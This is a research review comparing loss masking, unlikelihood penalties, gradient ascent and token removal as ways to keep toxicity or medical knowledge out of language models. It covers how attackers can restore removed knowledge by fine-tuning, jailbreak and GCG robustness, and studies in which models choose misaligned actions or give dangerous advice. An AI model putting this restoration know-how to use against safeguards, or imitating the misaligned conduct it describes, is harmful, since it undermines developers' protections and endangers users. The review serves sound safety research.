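The gradient may explain the uneven results. The penalty pushes against each word with a strength equal to the probability the model gives it. The digits of a stranger's phone number are nearly unpredictable, so they get almost no push, while the predictable words around them in the flagged sentence get a strong one. Insults are more predictable than the digits, so the penalty pushes harder on them.

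### Confident predictions take the most pressure

The unlikelihood gradient on a word's logit equals the probability the model gives that word, so a word predicted at 0.98 gets a gradient of 0.98. This works well for a harmful habit, because the penalty is strongest on the words the model is most likely to write and fades as they become rare. But a word can also be near-certain for reasons unrelated to harm. In "I look forward to hearing from you", almost any model confidently predicts "from". If a classifier wrongly flags the sentence, the penalty is largest on that word and makes the model worse at an ordinary English phrase. If the sentence is masked instead, the model only loses a little practice at predicting it.

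Wang and colleagues used a classifier to give every sentence a toxicity score between 0 and 1. In the masked runs, they left everything above 0.0001 out of the loss. In the unlikelihood runs, they penalised only text above 0.99, because also penalising the "possibly toxic" text between the two thresholds made the model slightly worse. They explain that penalising a lot of normal text distorts what the model writes in general.

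Even with the stricter threshold, the penalty affected harmless text. On unseen non-toxic Reddit comments, perplexity was 17.9 with the unlikelihood loss, 17.1 with masking, and 17.2 for the model trained only on harmless Reddit sentences. On the general web and book text that made up most of the training data, all three scored 10.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from the Reddit style as a whole, and they recommend masking where harmful and harmless text share a domain. Their runs do not isolate the effect of the loss, though, because the masked models had no loss on about 115 million tokens, while the unlikelihood models penalised 34 million of these and trained normally on the other 81 million.

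A cruder penalty, called gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss. In the three-word example the gradients become 0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. The push on the harmful word is now $1-p$, so it is weakest when the model gives the word a high probability and strongest when the word is already unlikely. The loss also has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering the word's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million and further.

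*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), which tried to make a trained model forget the Harry Potter novels, explains why its method doesn't rely on penalising the text by reversing the loss (gradient ascent). After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model gives "Ron" such a high probability that the gradient is tiny. It would take a very large number of steps to displace "Ron" as the top answer, and "Hermione" would then replace it. Reversing the loss on a line such as "My name is Harry" would also damage the model's general understanding of how people introduce themselves. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) warns that prolonged gradient ascent can degrade a model until it is practically unusable.

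### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Those warnings concern finished models, whereas Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried gradient ascent during pretraining, with medicine as the domain to be forgotten. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and they left the top 20% by token count out of ordinary training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient ascent step on documents from the top 5%, at three to five times the usual learning rate.

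They then simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the released model on medical papers from PubMed, and counted how many tokens it took to match the PubMed loss of a model trained on everything. The table gives the results for the largest models. The loss columns show the change from the unfiltered model, and a higher loss means worse performance.

| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology questions | Loss on medical questions | PubMed tokens needed |
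|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Removal of medical tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Unlearning after pretraining | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering plus gradient ascent | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Attacking the ascent model took 20 times as much fine-tuning as attacking the filtered one, and the penalty did little added damage to performance on general text or biology. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model. But the penalty did not prevent the attack, which needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining and roughly the length of a few hundred research papers. On medical questions, rather than PubMed loss, the model with removed tokens had caught up with the ascent model by the end of a longer attack. Each result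 also rests on a single pretraining run.

Two design choices help to explain why ascent didn't wreck the models. Ordinary training on the other documents kept restoring general ability between the ascent steps, and the researchers kept separate optimiser statistics (the running estimates that scale each update) for the two kinds of step. In a side experiment with shared statistics, the model's PubMed loss was 11 points above the unfiltered model's instead of 0.5, but its loss on biology abstracts also rose by 25.6 instead of 0.6. The model needed no more fine-tuning to relearn medicine, and nearly all the extra medical loss vanished within the first few fine-tuning steps. A very high loss on penalised text can therefore be a poor sign of how hard the subject is to teach again.

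Glarou and Jaggi also compared gradient ascent with six alternatives in the smallest model. One stopped lowering a word's probability once it fell below what it would be if all words were equally likely, and others trained the model towards a flat distribution or towards the predictions of a weaker model. Plain ascent gave the best trade-off between resistance and general loss. The comparison left out the unlikelihood loss. It also left out loss masking, since the token-level baseline replaced medical words with a placeholder, so the study doesn't show how much a penalty would add to masking.

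Penalising whole documents also changes how the model learns to use context. When a single insult is masked or penalised, the words after it keep their ordinary loss. When gradient ascent is applied to every word of a medical document, the loss on the later words is reversed too, so training pushes the model to make worse use of the medical text it has just read. This would suit a developer who wants to withhold a capability, but it would be a mistake for one who wants a good moderator of toxic comments. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the ascent only to the medical tokens in those documents, they saw less damage to the model's performance in biology but also somewhat less resistance to fine-tuning.

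### A wide mask and a narrow penalty

Masking is a safer default than penalising. It has no strength setting to tune, it can't drive the loss to extremes, and if a harmless span is masked by mistake, the model only misses the chance to learn from predicting it. Developers can therefore set a low threshold and mask borderline text. The benefit depends on the model not having already learned the harmful behaviour, and on the text still in the loss containing better ways to finish the same sentences.

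Penalties give a stronger assurance because they don't depend on either condition. They directly reduce the probability of the unwanted prediction, and in the medical experiments the effect lasted. But they are not a guarantee, since the probability may move to the next harmful phrase and an attacker can still fine-tune the subject back in. Penalties also need cleaner labels. Wang and colleagues penalised only text that their classifier was nearly certain about, and Glarou and Jaggi drew their penalty set from a quarter of the material they filtered out. Glarou and Jaggi note that wrongly including a document in that set does more harm than wrongly filtering one, because the model then trains against useful material as well as missing it.

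A developer could use both methods on one corpus, masking everything that looks suspicious and penalising only the small core that is almost certainly harmful. Wang and colleagues did not try this, because their unlikelihood runs trained on the borderline text as usual. Combining the methods would also make the comparison between them cleaner, because the masked and penalised models would differ only in how they treat the core.

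## Does masking toxic text make a model write less of it?

Only one published study, the Reddit study by Wang and colleagues, appears to have trained a language model on masked toxic text and then measured how much toxic text it writes. They call their method SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), a name that covers both loss masking and the unlikelihood loss. The masked model wrote less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same comments. A model that had never seen the comments wrote the least, so masking limited the increase in toxicity but did not bring it below its starting level.

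### Five ways to train on the same threads

Wang and colleagues started from checkpoint 737 of OLMo 1B, the last one before the finished model (checkpoint 738), and repeated the remaining 1,020 training steps, about 4 billion tokens, with the original settings. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, that is a little over 0.1% of the model's training.

They replaced some of the original documents in this last stretch with Reddit documents from March to December 2023 that failed the toxicity filter OLMo's developers had applied to Dolma, their training data. These documents contained about 212 million tokens, roughly 5% of the total.

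The researchers scored the sentences with the classifier that Dolma's developers used, then divided them into not toxic, possibly toxic and definitely toxic using thresholds of 0.0001 and 0.99. The lower threshold is so low that the middle group probably contains a lot of harmless text. The five models differ in how their training handled each group.

| Model | Not toxic, 97M tokens | Possibly toxic, 81M tokens | Definitely toxic, 34M tokens |
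|---|---|---|---|
| Control (the finished OLMo 1B) | absent | absent | absent |
| Low-risk baseline | ordinary loss | absent | absent |
| Toxic baseline | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | ordinary loss |
| Masked | ordinary loss | loss set to zero | loss set to zero |
| Unlikelihood | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | penalised |

The most informative comparison is between the masked model and the low-risk baseline. Both train on Dolma text and the harmless Reddit sentences with the ordinary loss, and neither learns to predict the other 115 million tokens. Only the masked model reads those tokens as context, so a difference between the two should mostly reflect the effect of reading toxic text. Wang and colleagues trained each type of model three times, changing the order of the data and the choice of Reddit documents.

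### What the models wrote

To measure generation, the researchers used greedy decoding to have each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings from the web. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, scored each continuation from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues plotted the scores but gave no table of values, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps. The toxic baseline wrote significantly more toxic text than every other model, as expected, since it was trained to predict the comments. The control wrote the least toxic text.

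According to the paper's abstract, the method improves understanding "without increasing" toxic generation. This overstates the results, because the control scored lowest for toxicity and, in a later test, the masked model's toxicity rose as the researchers added more toxic text. On this evidence, a developer who only wants less abuse would do better to leave the comments out, as OLMo's developers did. Masking is worthwhile only if the model gets something useful from reading the comments.

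Greedy decoding also makes the test rather lenient. In the earlier example, a model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2 and "man" a probability of 0.5 in the same place. Greedy decoding always writes "man", while ordinary sampling, which draws words in proportion to their probabilities, writes "idiot" one time in five. A model can therefore become much more likely to write insults without its greedy score changing. Sampling many continuations per prompt would have revealed such a change.

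A more direct check would have been to measure the models' perplexity on toxic comments that were not in their training data. Wang and colleagues say their aim is a model that predicts high-risk text poorly and the low-risk text around it well. They report perplexity only on general text and on non-toxic Reddit comments, so they test only the second half of that aim.

The scoring is another weak point, since no person rated the continuations. Google DeepMind (2021) reported that in its own work on toxicity, Perspective's scores agreed well with human ratings at first. As stronger interventions made the model less toxic, the link disappeared for the texts that Perspective scored as most toxic. Human raters also often found cases ambiguous, such as sarcasm, news reports of violence and passages that quoted toxic text to disagree with it. If the same holds for masking, some of the masked model's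 highest-scoring continuations may be harmless, and a small gap between that model and the control would be hard to interpret. The large gap between the toxic baseline and the rest is much less likely to come from scoring errors.

### What the models recognised

The second measure tested whether the models had learned to recognise toxicity. The researchers fed each model comments from CivilComments, a collection of public comments that people rated for toxicity, and recorded the activations of its last layer. They trained a linear probe on the activations from 8,000 comments to separate toxic from harmless ones, and tested it on another 2,000. Half of each set was toxic. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

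The table compares these results with the others. The perplexity column shows how well each model predicts unseen, non-toxic Reddit comments, and lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity of its continuations | Recognition of toxic comments | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | lowest | worst | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | below the toxic baseline | no improvement | 17.19 |
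| Toxic baseline | highest | better than the control | 17.41 |
| Masked | below the toxic baseline | better than the toxic baseline | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | below the toxic baseline | better than the toxic baseline | 17.91 |

The low-risk baseline trained on 97 million tokens from the same threads and became better at predicting Reddit text, but no better at recognising toxicity. So familiarity with Reddit doesn't explain why the masked model got better at recognising toxicity. That improvement presumably came from the 115 million tokens the model read without predicting. This is the strongest result in the study, and it fits the gradient account, in which the loss on later words trains the model's representation of a masked span.

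Masking cost the model nothing on harmless Reddit text, where it did slightly better than the toxic baseline.

More surprisingly, both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the toxic baseline, which had read the same text and also trained to predict it. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. The unlikelihood model plausibly did better because its penalty applies only in definitely toxic sentences, so it gains from being able to tell them apart. That reason doesn't apply to masking, but the masked model's result might come from probing the last layer. Ordinary training shapes that layer's states to predict the next word, and masking removes this pressure inside toxic spans, which might leave the states holding more general information about the text. If so, a probe on a middle layer could rank the models differently, though nobody seems to have checked.

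The probe measures what a classifier built on top of the model could do. It does not test how the model itself responds to an abusive user, though Wang and colleagues want models to understand toxic text partly so that they can respond to such users. A developer building a moderation tool can mostly rely on the probe result, but a chatbot developer would need a further test.

According to the paper, both methods "set a new Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model beat them on both toxicity and recognition. The control also meets that definition, because no other model wrote less toxic text. The useful comparison is with the toxic baseline, which the masked model beat on both measures.

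### After instruction tuning, and with more toxic text

Wang and colleagues then instruction-tuned the models with a single pass over 150,000 examples from Tulu V2, a public set of instructions and conversations. Recognition improved in every model, and the two SLUNG methods still gave the best combinations of low toxicity and good recognition. So an ordinary amount of later training doesn't erase the advantage. The tuning data weren't chosen to bring toxic language back, though, so we learn little about what would happen if someone tried to do that.

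Another test varied the share of toxic Reddit text from 2% to 32% of a 1-billion-token training run (20 million to 320 million tokens). The main experiment used 5%. The test had only one model for each setting, so small differences could be noise.

More toxic text in the training data made both the toxic baseline and the masked model better at recognising toxicity. It also made both write more toxic text, but the increase was much smaller for the masked model. The unlikelihood model did about as well as the masked model when the data contained little toxic text, and worse when it contained more.

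The masked model's increase could have several causes. The classifier may have missed some toxic sentences, which then kept their ordinary loss. The retained sentences may have been harmless individually but still have taught the model the tone of a hostile thread, since adding more toxic documents also added more of these sentences. (In the main experiment, almost half of the injected tokens kept their loss.) Or reading the masked text may have changed the shared weights, making the model more likely to write similar text. A low-risk baseline at each amount would help separate the last cause from the other two, but the paper discusses only the toxic baseline and the two SLUNG methods at these amounts.

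The remedy depends on which cause dominates. A better classifier would fix the first. The second would need wider masks, perhaps over whole threads, and the third would be a limit of masking itself.

### Nobody attacked the masked models

Wang and colleagues argue that a model controlled by tags still learns to write harmful text and so remains open to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Masking is meant to avoid this, but they tested their models only with ordinary prompts and left jailbreaks to future work. They say a proper test would need control over the whole pretraining dataset, so that no toxic text goes unmasked.

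That is a fair reason for not claiming robustness, but a rough test on the existing models would have taken little extra work. Researchers have run similar tests on related methods. Korbak and colleagues searched for provoking prompts and found their unlikelihood model the most robust against toxicity. Coalson's *IF-Guide* suppresses toxicity during training with influence functions, which estimate how much particular training data contributed to a model's behaviour. Treated versions of Pythia-410M were up to about twice as robust as the untreated model against GCG, a program that searches for strings of characters that provoke a chosen output. Coalson attributes this to suppression, which means that an attack has to shift the model's output further to succeed.

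Masking may not do as well, because it doesn't train the model against toxic words, and the masked model has also learned more about what toxic text looks like. The masked model may still be harder to attack than the toxic baseline, but probably not harder than the control. No published experiment settles this.

### No replication so far

No one appears to have published a replication of the toxicity result on another model or with another toxicity classifier. The closest support is for the finding about recognizing toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports experiments with OLMo 1B models trained on different proportions of clean and toxic text. As the proportion of toxic text rose, the models' representation of toxicity became "less entangled", meaning that its direction in their internal activations overlapped less with those of other concepts. A linear probe should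 find such a direction easily, which fits the improvement that Wang and colleagues measured.

The same paper also supports a rival strategy, in which a developer might keep the loss on toxic text and correct the model later. It explores whether training on more toxic text makes a model easier to control afterwards, so that the final model writes less of it. No published work appears to compare the two strategies on the same data.

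Yuan and colleagues also tried masking the loss on wrong words they had planted in their training data. They knew exactly which words were wrong, but masking did not reduce the damage from the plausible ones. The damage was worse prediction of clean text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to toxicity. It shows, though, that a mask covering exactly the harmful words can fail when the harm comes from reading them as context.

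### Text about misaligned AI systems

Developers might also want to mask stories about misaligned AI systems, which Rathi and Radford suggested reducing. No published study has tested masking these stories, but three have tested something similar.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and varied only the material about AI. One model trained on unfiltered text. For another, a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data removed most discussion of AI. Two more trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

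The researchers then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
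| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

None of the four models used a loss mask. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised the rate by only 6 points on the covered scenarios and not at all on the others, so masking those stories could show very little. Removing the discussion of AI that occurs naturally on the web lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points, so masking that discussion instead would probably be a better test. It would show whether a developer can keep the text as context and still get most of the benefit of deleting it.

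The much larger effect of good examples matters here because masking doesn't teach the model what to write in place of the masked text. If models behave better mainly because they have read about AI systems behaving well, masking the bad stories might do little without good ones.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trains a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents about misbehaving AI systems. It keeps the ordinary next-token loss on the misbehaviour instead of masking it, and uses a special token to mark the setting in which the misbehaviour is allowed. One of the documents shows how hard it would be to label such text for masking. In it, an AI assistant tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to keep an eye on the symptoms for a couple of days. The advice could kill someone, but it is polite, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass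 it. A researcher's note then explains what is wrong with the advice, and a developer would have to decide whether to mask the note as well.

*TAME* is the closest test of masking itself, though it concerns misaligned behaviour and not text about AI. The researchers took a Llama model that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and scored each token of the advice by how much the fine-tuning had raised its probability. They then fine-tuned a fresh Llama model of about a billion parameters on the same advice, with the loss switched off for the top-scoring 40% of response tokens. They asked this model eight questions unrelated to medicine, 100 times each, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

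The model gave misaligned answers 8.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.4% of the time with the targeted mask. Masking the same number of tokens at random gave 8.0%, so leaving out part of the loss isn't enough by itself. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rates were 4.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.1% with the targeted mask and 6.4% with the random one. Neither model gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning, so here too the targeted mask limited the increase that fine-tuning caused.

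The top-scoring tokens also tended to be the ones the model predicted least accurately, so masking them removed more of the training signal than masking random tokens did. The model may have stayed well behaved partly because it learned less from the advice. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a comparison with a mask matched for difficulty. They ran each condition only once. Their method also requires training a misaligned model first to find the tokens to mask. This is feasible for a few thousand medical answers but much less so for a pretraining corpus.

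The computing required probably explains some of the gap in the evidence. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas a run in the toxicity study took at most four older A100 chips for 36 hours. But Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of their benefit. If masking is similarly effective late in training, a developer could test it on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

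## Can a masked subject be learned anyway, or brought back by fine-tuning?

Masking text about toxins is harder to get right than masking toxic comments, because the model has to lack the knowledge even when someone with a copy of the model tries to train that knowledge in. The best evidence comes from Rathi and Radford's medical experiments. Masking made their models very bad at medicine, but undoing it took less than a quarter as much further training as undoing removal.

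### Three ways to keep medicine out

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They first tried ordinary web text, but even their largest models then did poorly on medical tests, so a filter would have had little medical ability to remove. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or wellness advice.

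At each size, one model trained on all the data. A second trained with the loss masked on every token that a classifier labelled medical, and a third with those tokens replaced by a placeholder. A fourth trained without the documents that a separate classifier labelled medical.

Document filtering removes non-medical text from this corpus and leaves plenty of medical text in it. The classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half the tokens in them were medical. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, so many of the documents that the filter kept contained some. To compare document filtering with token-level filtering, the researchers varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50% in models of 521 million parameters. They measured loss on medical papers and on biology papers, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. For the same loss on medical papers, token-level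 filtering raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did.

### Compute slowdown

A higher loss on medical text is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers converted it into compute, the amount of calculation used in training. They worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to match a filtered model's loss on medical papers. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that smaller amount.

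For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and over 7,000 times with removal. Both token-level methods outperformed document filtering at every model size.

Under the common rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter, doubling a model's size also doubles its training text, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A 30-fold slowdown is then equivalent to dividing the parameter count by about 5.5. By this rough conversion, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents predicts medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with removal does about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

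The larger factor is somewhat uncertain, because 22 million parameters is well below the smallest model in the main series. The estimate seems to depend on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models to smaller sizes, or on an even smaller baseline.

The slowdown also grows with model size. Suppose that the loss on medical text falls with compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives the slowdown

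$$S(C) = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha},$$

which increases with $C$ whenever $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. That is the pattern Rathi and Radford found: extra compute still made the filtered models better at medicine, but at a slower rate.

Masking also has to start early to work well. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. This suggests that masking only during continued pretraining would be a poor way to withhold a subject.

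### Exam questions and open answers

Loss on medical text tends to overstate how well masking works, because it tests the predictions that masking leaves untrained. As explained earlier, training lowers the score of a word that appears only in masked spans and never raises it. A masked model could therefore have learned which drug treats a disease and still give the drug's name a tiny probability. Rathi and Radford write that loss is somewhat "privileged" by masking for this reason, and they added tests that don't depend on loss.

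Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problem, since the model answers with a letter and training did not systematically mask those letters. The researchers fine-tuned their largest models on 122,000 general multiple-choice questions, then tested them on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance. Their scores on other subjects held up, apart from a slight drop in biology under token-level filtering.

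In the last test, models fine-tuned for conversation answered commonly searched medical questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. According to the paper's main text, token-level filtering made the answers 4 times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, but a figure caption gives factors of 3 and up to 20, respectively. Document filtering caused a smaller drop.

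The sample answers show how little medical knowledge was left. Asked how adults get botulism, the masked model attributed the disease to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model trained with removal described cell division. Asked whether diabetic retinopathy can be corrected, the masked model gave sensible advice about diet and exercise for people with diabetes. That advice probably survived because the researchers' definition of medicine excluded wellness.

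These tests are good evidence that masking does more than stop a model from writing medical words. If the masked model had learned medicine well by reading it, it should have picked the right letter more often. A model can still have partial knowledge that these tests miss, which could make the subject quicker to teach again.

### Learning a skill from everything else

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) looked for partial knowledge in models trained on chess games, where each move is a token. They masked the loss on moves made by a player in check, about 7% of all tokens, and left the moves in the input. A player in check must move the king to safety, block the attack or capture the attacking piece.

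By the usual measure, a masked model with 64 million parameters had not learned the rule. It put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But among the legal replies, it ranked the move actually played first in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance. A test based only on loss would have overstated how thoroughly masking worked.

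The model didn't need to read the masked moves to learn this. Other models were trained only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, they still ranked the played move first among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models. The models trained without checks learned a good deal from how pieces attack and defend in the rest of chess.

Marosi and Antal also give a formula for how much a masked skill suffers. Let $f$ be the share of the skill's tokens that keep their loss, and let the odds be the probability of legal escapes from check divided by the probability of moves that leave the king attacked. For models with the same loss on everything else,

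$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot\text{odds}(0).$$

The odds of a partly masked model are thus a weighted average of those of a normal model and a fully masked one. The fully masked model's odds work out to about 13% of the normal model's early in training and about 1.4% late in training. The gap widens because the normal model improves at the skill faster from direct practice than the masked model does from everything else. This would explain why Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective with scale.

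By the same formula, if the classifier misses 3% of the tokens late in training, the odds are $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.014$, or about 4.4% of the normal model's. That is roughly triple the 1.4% they would be if it missed none.

With no fitted parameters, the formula predicted the log odds of 15 partly masked chess models to within about 0.04. It worked fairly well for country capitals in a model with 7 billion parameters but less well for other skills, with errors from 0.26 to 1.7, so it is better treated as a description of some cases than as a general law.

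How far the chess result carries over depends on whether the masked subject can be inferred from other text. The rule about checks mostly can be, but the lethal dose of a toxin can't, though a textbook's explanation of how the toxin acts might partly follow from ordinary biology. Marosi and Antal tested this by also masking related positions, in which no one was in check but a careless move would have exposed the king. That cut their estimate of what the model learned from the rest of the corpus by 63%. Two random masks cut it by 33% and 19%, close to the shares of positions they masked. A developer who wants a model to be thoroughly ignorant of a subject may therefore have to mask related subjects too, and for weapons those include useful parts of biology and chemistry.

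### Teaching medicine back

Rathi and Radford tested recovery with a method that Glarou and Jaggi later adopted. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. For each model they chose the learning rate that reached that loss in the fewest steps, as a competent attacker would.

They compared filtering with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that tries to remove a subject from a finished model. RMU works on the model's internal states at one middle layer. It trains the model so that, on text from the forget domain, those states move towards a fixed random vector, and on other text they stay where they were. Its loss has the form

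$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the state of the model in training, $h_0$ is the state of a frozen copy of the original, $u$ is the random vector, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two parts. Medical text then produces something like noise halfway through the network, and the later layers can't do much with it. Rathi and Radford ran it for 1,000 steps, with PubMed papers as the text to forget and books from Project Gutenberg as the text to retain.

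The table shows how much fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed. The first column comes from the reported factors, and the second shows those factors divided by the figure for masking.

| Protection | Tokens needed, relative to RMU | Tokens needed, relative to masking |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 0.3 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 | 1 |
| Removal | 13 | 4.3 |

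Removal thus resisted fine-tuning about 4.3 times as long as masking did. Because the reported factors are rounded, the true ratio could be between about 3.6 and 5.4. Masking resisted fine-tuning twice as long as document filtering did.

Fine-tuning undid RMU first, although it had looked the strongest. The RMU model started with a loss on medical text about three times that of the model trained with removal, but its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps. The filtered models improved more gradually.

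In absolute terms, it takes little fine-tuning to undo any of these protections. According to Marosi and Antal's summary of the study, fine-tuning restored the unfiltered baseline with less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining used. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is at most about 70 million tokens for the largest model, compared with roughly 36 billion in pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that removal beat document filtering, but by much less. Bringing the subject back took 1.3 times as much fine-tuning after removal as after document filtering in their smallest model, and 2.2 times as much in their largest. In the earlier study, the factors in the table imply a ratio of nearly 9 at 1.8 billion parameters. The advantage may grow with model size, but the studies also used different optimisers and filtering rates, so either study's ratio could be closer to the true one for a larger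 model. Glarou and Jaggi did not test a masked model, so the comparison between masking and removal comes from one study.

### What reading might leave behind

The obvious explanation for the gap is that the masked model has read the medical text. When "insulin" is masked but later words in the sentence mention blood sugar and still count toward the loss, the model can lower its loss by learning how insulin relates to blood sugar. A model that sees a placeholder instead of "insulin" can't learn this from the sentence. This concern led Rathi and Radford to test removal as well.

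Part of the gap may arise because, under removal, words that the classifier nearly always marks as medical hardly ever reach the model as input, so their input embeddings get almost no training. An attacker then has to teach the model to read these words as well as predict them, which would slow the attack even if the masked model had learned no medicine as such. A fairer comparison would first fine-tune both models on medical text with the loss on the medical words still masked, so that both could learn to read it, and only then start the attack. Neither study did this.

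A skill that looks absent can return almost at once if the model lacked only practice in writing it. When Marosi and Antal restored the loss on replies to check in their chess experiments, the first million tokens, 0.9% of the data the same model needed when trained from scratch, moved a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check. The ranking among legal replies didn't change, presumably because it was already good. Other models were trained on text descriptions of molecules, with the loss masked on the digits that close a ring of atoms. They gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 after two training steps with the loss restored.

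The researchers also tested whether these models would learn any new rule just as quickly. They shuffled the move labels for positions in check to create a rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch but unrelated to the rest of chess. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the true rule, so the earlier training had prepared them for the true rule in particular.

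The claim that reading gave the masked model a useful head start in medicine fits both sets of results. The chance-level exam scores count against the stronger claim that it had already learned much of the subject, since a model that only lacked practice in writing drug names should have scored above chance. Rathi and Radford also probed the models' activations and trained the models to refuse medical questions, which gives a more direct view of what the models retained.

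### Better models relearn faster

Marosi and Antal restored the masked loss at different points in training and counted the tokens needed to reach a set level of skill. For chess, the best checkpoints needed at most 0.10–0.78% as many tokens as training from scratch, or 3.1–7.5% when including 50 warm-up steps that contained no replies to check.

The more a model had learned in general, the fewer tokens it needed to learn the masked facts. In two training runs of models with 7 billion parameters, the researchers masked each country's capital where it appeared within 128 tokens after the country's name, then restored the loss at six points in each run. When they restored it at any of the first three points, neither model reached the set level. At the last three points, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens needed from scratch, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. By the end,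 a shuffled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the real one.

Many of the models started near the bottom of the scale on the masked skill, and among those the starting score barely predicted how quickly the skill would return. It ranked pairs of models correctly 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. The expected score of a normally trained model of the same size and general ability was a better predictor, ranking 85% of pairs correctly. A masked model that scores at chance on a medical exam may therefore be easy or hard to retrain, and a developer can't tell which from the exam score.

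Both scaling trends in the medical study follow from this. As models got larger, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew, but the fine-tuning needed to close it shrank as a share of pretraining. A large model could therefore score very poorly on the forget domain even though an attacker could restore the knowledge with relatively little fine-tuning.

Leaving a small part of the subject unmasked also helps an attacker. Chess models trained with the loss kept on 3% of replies to check needed only a quarter as much training afterwards as models trained with all such replies masked. An attacker can also train only one upper layer, or a small add-on to the weights. This took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training the whole network, but still far fewer than training from scratch.

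Training a chess model on replies to knight checks, which no piece can block, raised its probability of a legal reply to other knight checks from 57% to 90%. Where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, so the training brought back only the narrow skill it covered. If dangerous subjects behave the same way, an attacker would need material that covers most of what they want the model to do, and some of that material is hard to get.

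A skill that was never trained was also harder to bring back than one that was trained and then removed. Marosi and Antal compared fully masked chess models with models that had learned to respond to check and then lost the skill through gradient ascent, an RMU-like method or a long period of training without the loss on those replies. The masked models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the set level. After gradient ascent, models recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of ordinary training, even with replies to check still masked. In web text, where the skill was subject-verb agreement, the advantage of masking was smaller and less consistent because the removal methods hadn't reduced the skill as far as masking had.

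### Document filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

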